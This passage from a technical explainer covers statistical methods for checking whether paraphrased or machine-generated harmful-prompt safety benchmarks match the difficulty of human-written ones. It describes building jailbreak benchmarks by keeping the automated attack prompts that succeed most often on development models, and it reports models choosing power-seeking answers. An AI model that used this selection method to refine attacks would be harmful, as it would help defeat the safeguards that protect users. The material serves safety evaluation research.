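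*SHELF* (2026) cites research by Majurski and Matuszek in which benchmarks generated from real documents reproduced the rankings from human-curated ones.

The gap on DROP is too large and consistent to be chance, but machine authorship may not be the only cause. DROP's original writers had to find questions that an older model could not answer, and Gill and colleagues did not require this. Requiring annotators to agree may also have removed some of the harder generated questions. The human-written sample was also unusually hard: GPT-4o scored 62.8 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 other DROP questions, almost the same as its 83.9 on the generated set. The generated questions were therefore easier than the human ones for the same passages, but perhaps no easier than DROP as a whole. The finding about review holds either way, because the researchers had compared the two kinds of question side by side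 without noticing a problem.

### Whether the result applies to harmful prompts

Reviewers of harmful prompts also check items against written rules, so they would probably miss changes in difficulty too. The size and direction of these changes are harder to predict.

Generated prompts may be easier than human-written ones. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items followed the guidelines more closely because they were simpler. A harmful prompt with a simply stated purpose is likely to be easier to refuse, so a generated safety benchmark could make models look safer than a human-written one would.

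But difficulty means different things in the two settings. A reading question is hard if a model cannot work out the answer, while a harmful request is hard if a model understands it well enough to help and fails to refuse. Some safety pipelines also keep only prompts that have already succeeded against a model, which raises difficulty. Gill and colleagues mostly tested new questions on old passages, whereas a paraphrase keeps the content of its seed, so its difficulty should usually change less.

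### Anthropic's human-written and machine-written questions

A comparison closer to safety testing uses Anthropic's Advanced AI Risk dataset from 2022. It has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as a model's inclination to seek power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest. In 2024, researchers gave both the human-written and model-written questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If both sets measured the same tendency equally well, each model should have answered them similarly.

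The models' answers to the human-written and machine-written questions differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the machine-written ones. Yet an LLM judge rated the machine-written questions higher for quality, at 8.1 out of 10 against 7.2. The researchers found it hard to tell the two kinds apart when they read a random sample, although a simple classifier could separate them almost perfectly.

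When the researchers used a newer model to generate questions and steered it towards the topics in the human-written set, the gap shrank to two or three points. The original gap therefore probably came from the choice of topics and the older model's weakness, and might not appear in a new benchmark.

The study has limits as evidence about difficulty. The questions were not matched in pairs, and some had defects that careful reviewers should catch, such as a hint about which answer to pick. The researchers also found reversed answer keys in the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories. If the 88% came from a reversed key, the correct figure would be 12%, and the gap would be 13 points in the opposite direction. The significance tests used four repeated runs, so they measure variation between runs but not between questions. The questions are about what a model would prefer to do, so the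 results may not hold for requests for harmful help.

### Comparing seeds and paraphrases in pairs

To find out whether paraphrasing has changed a benchmark's difficulty, a team has to run models on both versions:

1. Remove paraphrases that have lost their seed's intent.
2. Choose a panel of models with a range of safety levels, leaving out the generator and the judge.
3. Before seeing any results, fix the scoring rule, the number of attempts per prompt and the largest change in the failure rate that would be acceptable.
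4. Run every model on every seed and paraphrase with the same settings. Run the seeds twice, to see how many outcomes change by chance.
5. For each model, count the pairs in which only the seed drew an unsafe response and those in which only the paraphrase did.
6. Test for a difference and for equivalence, then compare the rankings of the models.

Stanford AIMS Lab calculates that a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. A success rate based on one attempt per prompt is therefore not comparable with one based on many.

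The judge can also create a false difference if it makes more mistakes on one wording than on the other. Suppose the true rate of unsafe compliance is 5% for both wordings and the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses to each. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe responses to seeds but 4% of safe responses to paraphrases, the measured rates are 5.5% and 8.3%. People should therefore check some of the judge's labels for each wording.

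McNemar's test shows whether the paired outcomes differ by more than chance. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the seed drew an unsafe response, and *c* the number in which only the paraphrase did. If paraphrasing made no difference on average, each of these *b* + *c* pairs would be equally likely to count toward *b* or *c*. Pairs with the same outcome for both wordings do not affect the test. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), two methods have the same outcome on 11 of 20 cases, and one method wins eight of the other nine. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains that pairing makes the test more powerful because it controls for the difficulty of each item.

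A non-significant result does not prove that the difficulty stayed the same, because the sample may have been too small. For that, the team needs an equivalence test. With *n* pairs, the change in the failure rate is (*c* − *b*)/*n*, and its approximate 90% interval is

(*c* − *b*)/*n* ± 1.645 √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

If the whole interval lies within the tolerated change, the team can call the two versions equivalent at the 5% level. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

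The next table uses invented results for four models on 400 pairs, with a tolerance of three percentage points.

| Model | Unsafe on seeds | Unsafe on paraphrases | Seed only (*b*) | Paraphrase only (*c*) | McNemar *p* | 90% interval for the change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 (10.0%) | 38 (9.5%) | 10 | 8 | 0.81 | −2.2 to +1.2 |
| B | 56 (14.0%) | 48 (12.0%) | 22 | 14 | 0.24 | −4.5 to +0.5 |
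| C | 60 (15.0%) | 40 (10.0%) | 27 | 7 | Below 0.001 | −7.4 to −2.6 |
| D | 8 (2.0%) | 2 (0.5%) | 6 | 0 | 0.03 | −2.5 to −0.5 |

The two versions are equivalent for model A. The result for model B is inconclusive. The difference is not significant under McNemar's test, but the interval includes drops of more than three points. The paraphrases are clearly easier for model C.

Model D shows why the tolerance needs care. Its interval lies within three points, so it passes the equivalence test, yet the paraphrases eliminated three quarters of its failures. A three-point tolerance is far too wide for a benchmark that is supposed to distinguish a 2% failure rate from 0.5%. (With only six changed outcomes, the interval is also rough.)

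Researchers sometimes fix such a threshold in advance for other comparisons. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of whether the order of answer options affects a model's choices, set a minimum practical effect of five points before computing the results of its fix. A team testing for equivalence also has to decide how large a difference must be to matter.

A narrow tolerance requires many prompts. If 6% of pairs change outcome and the true average change is zero, a team needs about 570 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within three points. A tolerance of one point takes nine times as many, or about 5,100.

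Across the four models, the average failure rate fell from 10.25% to 8.0%. The 1,600 results are not independent, because all four models answered the same 400 pairs. One solution is to resample seeds with replacement, keeping all the results for each seed together, and recalculate the change thousands of times. *FutureBench* (2026), which compares prompts on 902 questions, calculates its intervals by resampling questions 5,000 times. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) ran 1,872 tests of AI agents using reworded versions of only 52 harmful requests. Urgent wording led to more unsafe actions than neutral wording on all three models, but the differences were still quite uncertain when the researchers compared the wordings request by request.

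In the example, model C fails most often on the seeds and model B fails most often on the paraphrases. That reverses the order of one of the six pairs of models and gives a Kendall's tau of 0.67. But B and C were only four failures apart on the seeds, so their original order was uncertain too. A reversal is worrying only if the team can tell the two models apart with confidence on both the seeds and the paraphrases.

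The team should also report how many outcomes changed. Zhou and colleagues found that many individual requests had different outcomes even when the average changed little. The same happened here with model A, whose rate moved by half a point although 18 of its 400 outcomes changed.

### Putting old and new prompts on one scale

Paired tests need a seed for every new prompt. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can compare prompts that are not paired. The most common version in the safety literature estimates one number for each model and two for each prompt:

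P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's level of safety and *b* is the prompt's difficulty (not the count *b* in McNemar's test). When *θ* equals *b*, the model responds safely half the time. The discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose a paraphrase raises a prompt's difficulty from 0 to 0.5, with *a* at 1.5. The rate of unsafe responses then rises from 18% to 32% for a model with *θ* = 1, and from 1.1% to 2.3% for a model with *θ* = 3. The change in difficulty is the same for both models, but the failure rate rises by 14 percentage points for the first and by about one for the second. Differences in difficulty are therefore easier to compare across models than differences in failure rates, provided the formula fits.

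Old and new prompts are on the same scale if the same models answer both sets, or if the new benchmark keeps some old prompts as anchors. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that models' estimated levels stay on a common scale even when the models answer different prompts. Anchors should stay private so that models are not trained on them.

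A chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab describes when difficulty estimates carry over from human-written to synthetic prompts. If each synthetic prompt is harder or easier than its human-written counterpart by about the same amount, the team can correct for that amount. The chapter suggests checking 20 to 50 human-written prompts and accepting the synthetic ones if the correlation between the two sets of difficulties exceeds 0.8. This is a rule of thumb illustrated by simulation, and such small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. An observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.92 with 20 pairs, and 0.67 to 0.88 with 50.

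The method also needs many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. To see how stable their estimates were, they split the models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating prompts using one half, and re-estimated their discrimination with the other. On AdvBench, the prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding mild assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. A team with four models should rely on paired tests instead.

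A single scale may not suit all safety prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying trait explained 47% of the variation in models' levels across the benchmarks, while three traits, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests but fell under different traits. AdvBench was grouped with a health benchmark, and these were the only two scored by matching text strings, so the scoring rule may partly explain the grouping. A team should therefore score old and new prompts with the same judge before comparing their difficulty.

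Item response theory can also spread out models whose raw scores are crowded near the top. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts on which 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. The estimated levels of those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of that spread comes from the formula, which stretches the ends of the scale. A model with a raw score of 99.9% failed only one of the 1,000 prompts, so its estimate depends heavily on a single response.

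The estimates can also help find defective prompts. If a prompt is harmless, safe models may answer it as readily as unsafe ones, so its discrimination will be close to zero. Reviewers can use this to choose which prompts to read again, though it does not prove that a prompt is defective.

### Using human performance as a reference

A prompt can be hard for models because it exploits a weakness or because it is unclear. AdvScore, a metric from Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, uses human answers to separate these cases. It applies item response theory to people and models together and gives each question the score

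*μ*(1 + *κ*) / (1 + *δ*)

where *μ* is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the same probability for a skilled model, *κ* is a bonus for questions that distinguish well between levels of skill, and *δ* measures disagreement among the most skilled people. A question that confuses experts therefore loses points even if models fail on it. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

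Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four question-answering datasets and ten models. Bamboogle was designed to be adversarial but scored −0.21 because models did better on it than people. FM2, a fact-checking set, scored −0.07, and TrickMe scored 0.13. TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four in 2020 but became much less so over the next four years as models improved. The team's own dataset, AdvQA, scored highest at 0.31, but this is not an independent test because the team used AdvScore to reward its question writers.

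AdvScore does not transfer directly to harmful prompts, since people are not tested on refusing them. The nearest equivalent would be to ask whether people recognise the request as harmful. If nearly all raters do and many models still comply unsafely, the prompt exposes a real weakness. If the raters are split, the prompt may be ambiguous. A team that uses multi-rater approval already has the votes for this comparison. But penalising disagreement would also count against subtle prompts, as strict voting does, and raters may disagree because of their values rather than their skill.

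### Selecting prompts by how models respond

A team can control difficulty by choosing prompts according to how models respond to them, instead of measuring difficulty afterwards. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built benchmarks this way in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They started with 200 requests from HarmBench, used existing automated methods to turn them into a large pool of candidate prompts, and tested these on four small open-weight "development" models. They then selected 500 prompts and tested them on ten other models.

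The table compares ways of selecting the single-turn prompts. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, and coverage is the share of the 200 requests that appear in the final set.

| Selection rule | Average success on other models | Separability | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that worked on the most development models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
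| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

Choosing the most successful prompts overall made the benchmark much harder, but it also dropped more than a fifth of the original requests and reduced the separation between models. When nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, there are few differences left to measure. Choosing the best prompts for each request kept every topic and most of the separation.

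Selecting prompts with development models ties the benchmark to those models. The 81.8% partly reflects the selection rule, so it does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, or even how often the original attack methods succeed. Zhang and colleagues tested for bias by leaving one family of models out of the development set and rebuilding the benchmark. Success rates on other models from that family changed by at most 1.6 points. In the ranking of ten models, leaving out a family reversed two or three of the 45 pairs, and building a benchmark from entirely different prompts reversed four. This is good evidence against a strong bias towards one family. However, all four development models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these tests cannot show whether much larger models would have led to a different selection.

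Some prompts also pass selection by luck. Suppose 10,000 candidates each have a 30% chance of working on any given model. About 81 will work on all four development models by chance, and a benchmark made from them will still succeed only 30% of the time on new models. The prompts in *Jailbreak Distillation* clearly differed in more than luck, because the selected ones beat the random ones on models not used in the selection.

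The same approach can keep difficulty constant instead of raising it. A team could write several paraphrases of each seed, use half its panel to choose a set with the same failure rates as the seeds, and confirm the match on the other half.

Human review is still necessary because harmless prompts can look like very successful attacks. In the earlier example, 4% of the prompts were harmless, and models complied with 95% of those and 5% of the valid ones. If a team counts any answer as a successful attack and keeps the 10% of prompts that four models answered most often, about 40% of the selected prompts will be harmless. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by having their judge compare each response with the original harmful request. A team that selects prompts by model behaviour should have people review them after selection, when there are fewer to read and a larger share may be defective.
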